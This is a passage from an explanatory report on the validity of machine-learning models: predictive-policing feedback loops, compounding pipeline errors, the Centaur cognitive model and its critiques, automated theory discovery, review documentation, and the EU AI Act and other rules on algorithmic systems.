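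The loop also weakens if residents report crimes, because reports do not depend on where the officer went. With reports and discoveries weighted equally, the formula in the study implies that the officer would go to the 11% area 54% of the time instead of the correct 52%. But the PredPol algorithm still seemed prone to runaway feedback when the researchers included reports. They propose discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how often police visit. If officers spend 90% of their time in one area, the city would drop 90% of the crimes they discover there. This roughly restored the correct shares in the simulations.

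All of this assumes that discoveries and reports both follow the true crime rate, but residents' reports often do not. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, in which a model trained on victims' reports predicted too few hotspots in districts where people reported less.

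Semsar and colleagues' own simulation covers 300 days in Baltimore. They found feedback in both predictive policing and hot spots policing, the older practice of patrolling places with many recent crimes. PredPol's algorithm was fairer and more accurate on average, but it amplified bias faster. In some set-ups the bias sent more patrols to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result. The simulation assumes that residents everywhere report 40% of crimes. It also treats the city's recorded crimes as all the crimes there were, so it can show how an algorithm might distort those records further but not how distorted they already were.

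### Field evidence against a simple loop

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports on a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions. Each day, officers received a map marking 20 boxes to patrol. The map was chosen at random from two versions, one made by a predictive algorithm and the other by the department's analysts. The share of arrests in each racial or ethnic group did not differ significantly between the two. Arrests inside the boxes were roughly twice as high on days when officers used the algorithm's map, but so was crime there, and arrests per crime were the same or lower.

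The trial is better evidence of what officers did than a simulation is, but its scope was narrower. It compared the algorithm with analysts, whose maps may have had the same bias. It ran for less than a year in each division, and the algorithm used data on burglaries and car thefts, which victims usually report themselves, rather than drug crime. Brantingham and Mohler also founded PredPol, according to The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias* (2020).

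*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) tested what happens inside the boxes. In November 2019, a large American police force added two types of burglary to the crimes PredPol used, which changed the boxes officers saw. The software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare places the old method selected before the change, when officers saw its boxes, with places it selected afterward, when they did not.

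Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, or nearly 30%, with no sign that it moved to neighbouring areas. Recorded traffic incidents may have risen, though the evidence for this was weaker. The direction of the loop therefore depends on the type of crime. Suppose the north and south each have 1,000 burglaries and residents report 40% of them. If extra patrols in the north prevent 30% of its burglaries, northern records fall from 400 to 280, so the next prediction will favour the south and the loop corrects itself. With traffic offences, extra patrols instead increase the number recorded, because police usually have to be present to record them.

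Jabri had no data on where officers went, but reports of gunfire roughly doubled in the boxes, which suggests that patrols did go there. Those reports were also one of PredPol's inputs, so they would have sent patrols back to the boxes, though the fall in other crimes was several times larger than the rise in gunfire reports. Treatment was still unequal as crime fell, since arrests for serious violence in and around the boxes fell for White people but not for Black people.

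The combined evidence supports the view that predictive policing is likely to produce a runaway loop when police discover most of the offences themselves, records from their patrols train the next model, and nobody adjusts for where the patrols went. It counts against the claim that predictive policing always produces such a loop.

### How errors compound in other pipelines

People who build AI systems have described similar chains outside policing. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 practitioners in India, East and West Africa and the United States. They use the term "data cascades" for data problems whose harmful effects build up in later stages. Of the practitioners, 92% reported at least one cascade. The researchers concluded that cascades are hard to see and slow to appear, but often avoidable. The interviews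 cannot measure how large the resulting errors were.

Two studies from 2026 try to quantify compounding error. Caban (2026), *Measurement Without Validity*, examines tests of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. The tests generate tasks, simulate users and judge the results. If these three stages keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, at most 42% (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75) remains. Caban calls this a heuristic rather than a theorem, and could not calculate it for any of five test set-ups because nobody had measured the judging stage in a suitable way. Multiplying the stages also assumes that errors never cancel, but sometimes they do. If a police force misses half of a district's burglaries and records the rest twice, the total is still correct.

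*Exactness at Inference* (2026) derives a more general limit for a chain of numerical steps. If step $k$ adds an error of at most $\varepsilon_k$ and multiplies any error it receives by at most $L_k$, the final error after three steps is at most

$$\varepsilon_1 L_2 L_3 + \varepsilon_2 L_3 + \varepsilon_3$$

If each of three steps adds an error of 1 and doubles the error it receives, the total can reach 7, but if each step halves the error it receives, the total cannot exceed 1.75. An early error is therefore not always the worst one, because later steps can enlarge it, as moving ten officers did, or shrink it, as dividing by the number of officers did.

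*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines labels from language models, where the usual standard error covers only the choice of texts, although the choice of model and prompt also affects the result. In two applications, on safety and ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

More data makes this overconfidence worse. Suppose the choice of texts contributes a standard error of 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 texts, and the choice of prompt contributes 2 points. The combined standard error is about 2.6 points. With 100,000 texts, the first part shrinks to 0.16 points but the total is still about 2, so a researcher who reports only the first part understates the error by a factor of more than 12. Averaging over several prompts and models reduces the error from prompt choice. Messing acknowledges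 that this improves reliability but that validity requires outside evidence. Every model and prompt could give the same wrong result, such as that the north has twice as many offenders as the south.

### Finding the stage

*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long data analyses, attributes a mistake to an earlier step only if the later step was reasonable given what it received and correcting the earlier result makes the final answer right or nearly right. A team can apply the same rule to a pipeline by replacing one input with a better version and rerunning the later stages with everything else unchanged. If the symptom remains, the fault is probably elsewhere, or there is more than one fault.

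| Symptom | Stage to suspect | Check that tells rival causes apart | Is a later repair possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model accurately predicts a gap in recorded rates between two groups | Outcome definition or data selection | Measure both groups in a way that does not depend on the institution, such as a victim survey or random inspections. If the gap disappears, it came from detection. | Yes, if the detection rates can be estimated. Otherwise the team needs new data. |
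| People with equal scores have different needs | Outcome definition | Train on another outcome with the same features. If the difference shrinks, the outcome was at fault. If not, suspect the features or too few cases. | Yes, if the files contain a better outcome |
| Annotators disagree | Annotation | Ask them to label some items again. If they repeat their own answers but still disagree with each other, suspect the definition. If they contradict themselves, suspect carelessness or unclear texts. | Yes, by relabelling, if the team kept the material |
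| A finding changes with the language model or prompt | Annotation | Have experts label a random sample. If they agree with each other, the machine labels are at fault. If they disagree, suspect the codebook. | Yes, with a correction based on the expert labels, once the definition is settled |
| A feature's effect has an implausible sign | Feature engineering or data selection | Remove features that the supposed cause could have affected. If the sign changes, one of them was a mediator or collider. If not, look for a missing common cause or a selected sample. | Usually, by refitting. Not if the dataset lacks the common cause or leaves out the people needed for comparison. |
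| A complex model barely beats a baseline | Data selection, feature engineering or model construction | Train on larger and larger samples. If the score keeps rising, there are too few cases. If it levels off for very different models, suspect missing information or chance. | More cases or better features may help, but nothing removes pure chance |
| The model did well in tests but badly after launch | Data selection or annotation | Have the original labellers judge a random sample of new cases. If the model matches their labels, the labelling standard has changed. If not, the cases or the meaning of the features have. | Yes, by retraining on recent cases with trustworthy labels |
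| Records rise wherever the model sends staff | Use of the model | Compare records per hour of staff time, and send some staff to places chosen at random. If only the total rises, staff are finding more because they are looking more. | Only with a log of where staff went |
| Predictions are accurate but outcomes do not improve | Problem selection or use of the model | Log what staff do, and offer the help to a random half of eligible people. If staff acted and the groups still do not differ, the help does not work. | Not by improving the model. The organisation has to change what it does with the predictions. |

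## Deciding how much theory a project needs

Few teams have the resources to write a definition, test a proxy and consult a sociologist for every model they build, and some critics think the effort is often wasted. The most radical of them, Chris Anderson, then editor of Wired magazine, argued in 2008 that with enough data, scientists can rely on correlations and no longer need models of why things happen.

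The philosopher Mel Andrews replies that no machine learning model is free of theory. Somebody decided what to record, how to sort it into categories and which errors the model should avoid, and each decision assumes something about the subject. That is true, but it doesn't show that making the assumptions explicit would improve the model, or that they should come from social science.

### Forecasts and discoveries that need no theory in advance

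An essay published by the American Social Science Research Council makes a more moderate case than Anderson's. Credit card companies use machine learning to spot fraudulent payments. If a model identifies fraud correctly, the company does not need it to explain why the fraud happened. Similarly, the essay says that a model predicting who will reoffend may teach us nothing about crime but can still be useful for assessing risk.

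A card company soon finds out whether its fraud model was right, because cardholders usually complain about payments they did not make. Recidivism records don't provide this check, because they also reflect where police patrol. The objection holds for card fraud and for other decisions that need only a forecast of something the records capture well. Radford and Joseph concede this for some tasks.

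A different objection is that theory can stop researchers from noticing what they did not expect. The handbook chapter *Computational and Machine Learning Models* (2020) argues that abundant data allow social scientists to rely less on testing hypotheses they had at the start. They can instead use machine learning to discover a concept, then to measure how common it is and what effects it has. Grimmer, Roberts and Stewart (2021) call their version of this approach agnostic because the researcher does not assume that any model is the true one and picks whichever works best for the task.

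Suppose a model sorts 50,000 complaint letters to a city hall into groups, and one group is about officials who send people from office to office. No codebook had a label for this. The researcher can name it, define it and count it in letters that were not used to discover it.

Laura Nelson's computational grounded theory has a similar sequence. A computer finds patterns in texts, the researcher reads some of the texts closely to interpret the patterns, and the computer then tests the interpretation on the whole collection. Radford and Joseph nevertheless count Nelson as an ally, because the researcher has to know which existing theories might apply. Theory enters this method later, when the researcher decides what a pattern means. Someone who wants to count complaints about being sent from office to office has to define what counts as one, wherever the idea came from.

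### Gambles: flexible models against prospect theory

Flexible models have also beaten established theories in direct competition. For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021), researchers asked people to choose between two gambles in each of 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as in the largest previous dataset. The best-known account of such choices is prospect theory, which in its basic form gives gamble $A$ the value

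$$V(A) = \sum_i u(x_i)\,\pi(p_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a possible payoff and $p_i$ is its probability. The function $u$ turns money into what it is worth to the person, and $\pi$ turns a probability into the weight the person gives it. The older expected utility theory uses the probabilities as they are. Suppose someone can have $40 for certain or a 50% chance of $100. The gamble pays $50 on average, but if $u$ is the square root, the certain $40 is worth 6.3 and the gamble only 0.5 × 10 = 5, so this person takes the $40.

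Researchers had proposed many formulas for $u$ and $\pi$. Peterson and colleagues let neural networks learn the best curves from about 9,000 of the problems and tested them on the rest. They also trained a network with no psychological assumptions. Accuracy in the table is the share of problems for which a model correctly predicted which gamble was more popular.

| Model | What it assumes | Accuracy |
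|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned curve | People judge payoffs subjectively | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, learned curves | They judge probabilities subjectively too | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | They switch between two versions of each curve, depending on both gambles | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Nothing about psychology | 84.81% |

The learned curves predicted better than any that people had proposed, and the unconstrained network did better still. This is evidence that a flexible model can find regularities that theorists had missed for decades.

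But the advantage depends on having a lot of data, and the existing theories did better on datasets as small as those from the earlier gambling experiments. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) explain that human choices are noisy, so standard machine learning needs very large samples to predict them. They recommend both collecting more data and building psychological assumptions into the model. Many social datasets are closer in size to those from the earlier experiments, and researchers often can't collect more by repeating what they study, such as a childhood, under thousands of different conditions.

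Peterson and colleagues also used the unconstrained network to improve the theory. They looked for the kinds of problems where the network had the greatest advantage and designed the mixture of theories to handle them. The mixture predicted new choices almost as well as the unconstrained network and needed less data, so a theory that people can read could capture most of the improvement.

Some problems involved dominated gambles, where every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other. An attentive person should always choose the better one. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) found that participants' choices in these problems were consistently closer to 50–50 than they should have been, and suggested that this dataset contains extra decision noise. If so, the networks partly learned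 how these participants answered online rather than how people weigh risks. As with the health-cost algorithm, measuring accuracy on held-out cases could not reveal this.

### Centaur: one model for 160 experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) went much further in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices, and wrote out each participant's session as text. They then trained a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to predict the choices, and called the result Centaur.

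Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They measured negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the person's actual choice. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.56 for a set of specialised cognitive models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. These scores mean that the models typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, 57% and 56%, respectively. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers had one to compare. It also predicted choices in some experiments outside its training data, including a familiar task with a new cover story about magic carpets.

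The comparison was a little unfair to the older models, because Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everyone, whereas psychologists usually fit a separate set to each person. The main criticisms, though, are about what Centaur learned.

#### Does it use the task or a shortcut?

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on four tasks after removing the instructions, and again after replacing them with an instruction always to answer "J". A model that followed this instruction would no longer have matched people's choices. Centaur still predicted those choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks. Given only the sequence of earlier choices, with no description of the task, it still beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their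 answers. However, its predictions were better with the correct instructions.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, partly answer this criticism. They trained 14 smaller models on the same data, then hid the content and feedback shown to participants but left the participants' choices visible. This removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance, so past choices alone cannot account for the models' accuracy. But on new experiments, only three of the 14 did better than the best ordinary language model that had never been trained on the experiments.

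#### Predicting a person or acting like one

Each prediction so far started from the participant's actual choices up to that point. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) let Centaur make its own choices instead. In one task, one of two options pays out more often for 50 turns, and then the other one does. People notice the change and switch, but Centaur switched much less clearly, and in some runs it never did.

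A model can predict well and still fail this test. Suppose a participant chooses the first option 55 times and then the second option 45 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the participant's last choice is right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first one. But when the model generates choices on its own, it repeats its first choice forever and shows no learning.

Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur behaved like people when it played alone in a different task, in which people explore more if they have more turns left. They compared rewards and one measure of exploration. When Namazova and colleagues followed the choices turn by turn, they did not find the human pattern. A team that wants to use such a model in place of participants should therefore check the specific behaviour it plans to study.

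#### What a good prediction explains

The critical commentary *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that even if the model behaved exactly like a person, it would be unclear what psychologists had learned. *Science* (2025) reported critics' complaints that Centaur could recall too many digits and respond at superhuman speed. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a path to a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Oh and Gobet agree that such models don't explain how people make choices, but see them as a way to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and therefore how much a theory could improve.

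Binz and colleagues give an example of that use. In an earlier experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. A language model produced the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. On a measure of fit where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A new formula that anyone can read, which weighed both considerations, scored 71.7, as good as Centaur.

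Centaur and the gambling study are strong evidence against the idea that accurate prediction has to start from an established theory. They are much weaker evidence about whether the early stages of a project need theory, because much of that work was already done. The experimenters had decided what each task was for, and the outcome was a participant's choice, which a computer records exactly. Nobody had to find a proxy for health need or work out which crimes the police had missed.

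### Which theory should a team use?

A team that wants to use theory may have too many theories to choose from. According to a commentary on the gambling study quoted by the NOMIS Foundation, there is "little consensus on the best decision theory or model" despite dozens of competing theories. Experts' preferences can also be wrong. The most popular modern version of prospect theory predicted better than the basic version on small datasets like the older ones, but slightly worse on the large dataset.

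More data will not always show which theory or model is right. Oude Maatman, in *Psychology's Theory Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it*, argues that psychologists cannot decide between many of their theories using the available data, and that writing the theories as equations does not change this. The SSRC essay describes a similar problem in machine learning, where very different models often predict equally well. If a model of salaries that uses graduate education predicts about as well as one that doesn't, its accuracy is weak evidence that education matters.

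The sociologist Duncan Watts argues in *Common Sense and Sociological Explanations* (2014) that sociologists often accept an explanation because they can imagine acting that way themselves. For example, it would seem obvious that homeowners vote more than tenants because they have more to protect, but if tenants voted more, it would seem just as obvious that they did so because they had more to complain about. Watts wants sociologists to test such explanations by whether they predict new cases, which is close to what machine learning researchers already do.

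Theories can carry prejudice too. Physiognomy was once a theory of human behaviour, and Radford and Joseph themselves note that it reinforced the racial, gender and class privileges of scientists and other elites. Adopting the accepted theory of the day would not have protected a project from that prejudice.

A team that leaves theory out is still choosing between theories. The hospital that used cost as a measure of need took a position on what need is, without saying so. A team facing several theories can run its analysis under each, as it would with competing definitions of a label. If the results differ, someone has to choose a theory and give reasons, but readers can at least see which results depend on that choice.

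### A definition that fits everything

Radford and Joseph define theory so broadly that their argument may be impossible to refute. They can count the builders' understanding of the subject as theory when a project succeeds, and blame missing theory when it fails. The Association for Psychological Science's *Surrogates for Theory* makes a related complaint about psychology, where "almost anything passes as a theory", including one-word explanations and circular restatements. Such explanations can account for almost any result afterwards but cannot predict a new one. An example is "He always votes Republican because of partisanship".

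Researchers can avoid the problem by stating in advance which theory they are using, which decision it changes, and what result would count against it. Fertility intentions came close to passing such a test in the Dutch birth study. A repair can also work without any theory, as it did for Google's flu estimates.

Radford and Joseph also group together three kinds of knowledge that are useful to separate. The first is knowledge of how the records were made, for instance that police record only the offences they learn of. The second is a definition of the construct, and the third is a theory of what causes what in society, such as Omi and Winant's account of race. Repairing the health-cost algorithm took the first two, and a good hospital administrator might have supplied both. There is strong evidence that projects need the first two kinds, but much weaker evidence that they also need a named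 theory from sociology, except where the aim is to explain something.

### Can a language model supply the theory?

Language models are trained on far more social science than any programmer has read, so a team might ask one for relevant theory. In 2026, several groups went further and let models develop theories themselves.

Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, describe a system called AutoCog. Researchers give it a task, limits on the possible experiments and models, and two theories to start from. It then repeats four steps:

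1. Design an experiment for which the two theories make different predictions.
2. Recruit people online and record their choices.
3. Compare the choices with both theories.
4. Rewrite the weaker theory, or replace it.

In one run on choices between products with expert ratings, AutoCog completed five rounds with 250 participants, and the average squared error of its best theory fell from 0.093 to 0.0097. The run also produced a new idea, that each extra point in a rating matters less than the one before. A preregistered study with new participants confirmed the theory's distinctive predictions.

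A system like this might only repeat theories it has read. To check, the researchers had it study simulated people who followed odd rules, such as always alternating between the options. It worked out several of these rules, but the strangest took more rounds because the system tended to favour well-known theories.

*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that theories produced by a system called Auto-Psych beat leading published theories in three areas of psychology. In one area, how people judge which of two series of coin flips looks more random, the winning theory had 17 parameters for the whole group and six more for each participant, while the most complex published theory had seven in total. Much of this complexity was necessary to fit the data, but a theory this large is harder to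 understand and to use elsewhere.

In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026), AutoCog studied Centaur instead of people. The better of its two final theories had an error of 0.021 on ten experiments with real participants, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for the two classic rules it started from. Theories that AutoCog had developed from those ten experiments had an error of 0.018. Centaur was good enough despite its faults, probably because AutoCog only needed it to be right about the differences between competing theories. The researchers recommend returning to real people when the theories start to make similar predictions, or when an experiment is unlike Centaur's training data.

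These results show that language models can develop useful theories, but not yet that they can make the judgements on which the health-cost algorithm or Smart Check depended. All three studies used narrow laboratory tasks that researchers had already defined, and the agents never had to judge whether a recorded variable was a fair measure of something like need or hostility.

Models may well be good at this too. A model asked to criticise cost as a measure of need would probably mention unequal access to care. But somebody has to ask, because models tend to label "hate speech" without questioning what the term means. A proper test would give models descriptions of real datasets with unpublished faults and compare the problems they find with those experts find. Even a model that passed could not decide for a hospital whether its programme exists to save money or to help the sickest patients.

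### A rule of thumb

Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that drawing any larger conclusion from a model's score requires extra assumptions. A team needs enough theory to defend those assumptions, and how much is enough depends mainly on three things.

- **Stability.** If the setting stays the same, or new outcomes arrive quickly enough to correct the model, the team can rely on regular testing. Otherwise it needs some account of why the features predict the outcome, so that it can tell when they might stop.
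- **Directness.** If the records capture the outcome itself, a score on held-out data means what it appears to mean. If they contain only a proxy, the team needs a definition of the construct, knowledge of how the records came about and a separate test of validity.
- **Use.** A forecast needs no theory of causes if the right response to it is already known. An explanation does, and so does an attempt to change the outcome, although a randomised trial can replace much of the theory.

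Even one unfavourable answer means the team has work to do, however good the other answers are. This rule generalises from a few cases, so a team should treat it as a starting point.

| Task | Stability | Outcome | Use | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag card fraud | Thieves adapt, but cardholders soon report mistakes | Fairly direct | Block a payment | Frequent tests on new cases |
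| Estimate this week's flu from searches | Searches change, but official figures follow | Indirect | Forecast | Regular correction for as long as the official figures continue |
| Track hate speech over ten years | Language changes | Indirect | Describe | A definition, and expert labels from every period |
| Choose patients for extra care | Fairly stable | Indirect | Intervene | A definition of need, a test of the proxy in each group, and evidence that the care helps |
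| Reduce school dropout | Fairly stable | Direct | Intervene | An account of why students leave, and preferably a trial of the remedy |

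## Reviewing a system: documents, tests and legal duties

Regulators, buyers and journal referees usually see only what a model's builders send them. Builders tend to put the accuracy score first, but the score depends on earlier choices of outcome, dataset and baseline. A reviewer should therefore ask for documents in the order the team made its decisions, and read about the purpose and the outcome before looking at any score.

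| Stage | Document to ask for | What a sufficient answer contains | Sign that convenience decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Project brief | The decision, who makes it, the estimand, and evidence that the planned action helps | The brief starts from the data the organisation already has |
| Outcome | Measurement note | A definition of the construct, an outcome the team rejected, and a comparison with an independent measure in each group | "This field was complete" |
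| Data | Datasheet and count of exclusions | Who is missing, why, and how they differ from the people the model will be used on | "We used all available data" |
| Features | Feature list | A reason for each feature and the date when it enters the records | "The algorithm chose the variables" |
| Labels | Codebook and each annotator's labels | Rules for borderline cases, agreement beyond chance, and a check against expert labels | The team kept only the majority labels, or its prompt has no definition |
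| Model | Log of everything tried | A comparison with a simple baseline, on cases that played no part in choosing the model | The only baseline is guessing the average |
| Explanation | List of claims | Separate evidence for what the model learned and why | A chart of feature importance is the only evidence |
| Fairness | Table of errors by group | Counts as well as rates, and reasons for choosing these errors and groups | The groups are the ones already in the file |
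| Use | Monitoring plan | A log of what staff do, random checks of unflagged cases, and a result that would end the project | The plan tracks only accuracy |

A convenient measure, such as a column already in the dataset, may also be the best one. But a team that considered other measures can name one and explain why it was worse.

The reviewer should also check at least one claim in each document against the records, for instance by recalculating one group's error rate from the counts. If the outcome fails its test, the review should pause until the team has fixed the outcome, because the later scores, explanations and fairness figures all depend on it. The diagnostic table in the discussion of tracing failures lists checks for symptoms whose cause is unclear.

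### Checklists, datasheets and model cards

Several existing instruments cover parts of this material. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a 32-item checklist for research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Nineteen researchers from several disciplines agreed on the items, and a journal published a revised version in 2024. Authors who use it have to name the population their claim is about, justify treating the data as representative of that population, and report how much data is missing. They also have to rule out leakage, which occurs when a model learns from information that would not be available for a real prediction.

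Cantrell and colleagues completed the checklist for their study of hundreds of life outcomes, and their account of exclusions is a good example of a sufficient answer. They started with 1,616 survey variables, added 43 scales and other measures, and excluded 1,175 for reasons they list, which left 484 outcomes. They also ran their code twice on 46 outcomes and got identical predictions, which is useful evidence that the code is reproducible, but the health-cost algorithm could have passed the same test.

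The checklist item on the outcome requires a definition and descriptive statistics, but not evidence that the outcome captures the construct. A careful team will supply that evidence anyway, but another could fill in all 32 items without it.

Kapoor and colleagues leave commercial prediction outside the checklist's scope, partly because a company can often check whether its predictions came true. This is reasonable for advertisement clicks but less reasonable for welfare fraud or crime, where the records depend on who was investigated. Buyers of systems that predict fraud or crime therefore have good reason to use the checklist too.

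Two older types of document describe the data and the finished model. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) proposes questions about why a dataset exists, who it covers, what the label is, how the data were collected and cleaned, and what they should not be used for. One question is whether the data were observed directly, reported by people or inferred from other data, and whether anyone verified them. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposes a short document on a model's intended uses, its performance in different groups and conditions, and the reasons for choosing its metrics. Neither has a separate question on whether the outcome is valid for the purpose, so a reviewer has to add one.

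### Validity in the NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework treats validity and reliability as the foundation for other qualities such as safety and fairness. It defines validation as confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use.

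The result then depends on who writes the requirements. The health-cost algorithm passes if the hospital's requirement is to "predict next year's cost", but fails if it is to "find the patients who most need extra care". The framework does cover this problem in its part on understanding a system's context, where it lists construct validation among the things an organisation should document, along with the selection and suitability of data. A buyer can cite that item when asking for a measurement note.

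In July 2025 the White House told NIST, in its AI Action Plan, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. The list did not include validity, but a contract that relies on the framework should still name the version.

### Which duties in the EU AI Act apply now

The European Union's AI Act is binding and entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed several of them, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

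| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with two new bans on sexual material from 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as education, hiring and public benefits (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

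A high-risk system already on the market when its rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. But if it is intended for public authorities, its provider (the developer) and its deployer (the organisation using it) must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. In December 2026, the bans apply but the duties on high-risk systems do not.

Among those duties, the ones in Article 10 come closest to requiring theory. The amended text, given in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires providers to have practices for stating their assumptions, especially about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". They must also document where the data came from, look for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and identify gaps in the data. They must pay special attention to bias when a system's outputs influence its future inputs,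 as patrols did in the policing example. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, and suit the place and setting where people will use the system.

The health-cost algorithm's developer could have met the duty to state assumptions with one sentence: "We assume that patients with higher future costs have greater health needs." Article 10 does not specify how to test such an assumption, but a reviewer who sees it in writing can ask for the comparison with chronic conditions that exposed the fault. The duty to look for discriminatory bias also gives the provider its own reason to make that comparison.

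Testing for bias often requires sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health. A new Article 4a allows providers and deployers to process such data for this purpose when it is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough, subject to safeguards including deletion afterwards. This permission now also covers systems that are not high-risk, but it creates no duty to test them for bias. The original Act let small and medium-sized firms simplify their technical documentation. The amendments extend this option to some slightly larger firms, so a reviewer may receive less detail from them too.

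### Banned inferences

Three of the bans concern inferences that earlier sections questioned on scientific grounds.

- **Crime prediction.** Nobody may use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The recitals, which explain the Act's reasons, give nationality, level of debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics, in the version published by the Council of the European Union. The ban concerns predictions about individuals, so software that predicts only where crime will occur, as PredPol's did, generally falls outside it.
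- **Biometric categories.** Nobody may use biometric data to sort individuals by inferred race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not depend on accuracy, so it would cover commercial use of a classifier like the one in the dating-photograph study.
- **Emotions at work and school.** Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that reproduces Article 5, gives the exception to this ban: systems for medical or safety reasons.

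Recital 44 gives two reasons for the ban on inferring emotions. It cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and it notes that employers and schools have power over the people they monitor. The ban applies only in workplaces and schools. Elsewhere, emotion recognition is generally a high-risk use and is not banned, so weak science alone does not keep a system off the market.

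Personality is not on the list of banned biometric categories, so a tool that scored job applicants' personality from photographs could be legal. It would probably be high-risk, though, because the list of high-risk uses, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes systems that evaluate candidates. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in its guidance *Prohibited practices* that borderline cases need individual assessment.

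### What audits and checklists have achieved

New York City's law on automated hiring tools shows how little a mandatory audit can reveal. Since July 2023, it has required employers who use certain tools to publish an independent bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken it. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's own auditors found 17 possible cases.

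These audits are also too narrow. They compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races or gives them high scores, but the law does not require evidence that the scores predict job performance, so a tool that scored applicants at random would do well in an audit.

Checklists have a mixed record. Kapoor and colleagues cite research in which checklists improved reporting in other fields. But in a randomised trial by Hair and colleagues (2019) of 1,689 papers on animal research, asking authors to complete a checklist made little difference to reporting, and no paper in either group reported everything on it. The trial did not cover machine learning, and stricter enforcement might have worked better.

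Independent testing has a better record in the cases discussed here. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the health-cost algorithm because they had its scores and the patients' diagnoses and were free to compare them. Amsterdam's disclosures about Smart Check let outsiders calculate error rates by several definitions. These successes were picked after the fact, so they do not show how often such audits find a fault. They suggest that an auditor needs case-level records and a measure of the construct that the builder did not use for training. A legal duty to document assumptions gives the auditor something definite to test, but it does not provide the records or the measure.

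### A tender for a school-absence model

Suppose a European city with 24,000 secondary pupils wants to visit the families of those likely to miss more than a tenth of school days. It can afford to visit 600 families a year and invites bids for a model to find these pupils. One company offers a model that predicts unauthorised absence from 180 variables in five years of school records. The company reports an AUC of 0.88 and a bias audit with no adverse findings. For an extra fee, it offers classroom cameras to detect frustrated and unhappy pupils.

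The city should refuse the cameras at once, because they infer emotions in a school and the bid mentions no medical or safety purpose. It can then review the documents.

The city wants to reduce absence, so it needs evidence that visits work. It could assign the 600 visits by lottery among the 1,200 pupils with the highest scores. If about half of the pupils without a visit went on to miss too much school, the city could measure the effect to within about 6 percentage points by comparing the two groups.

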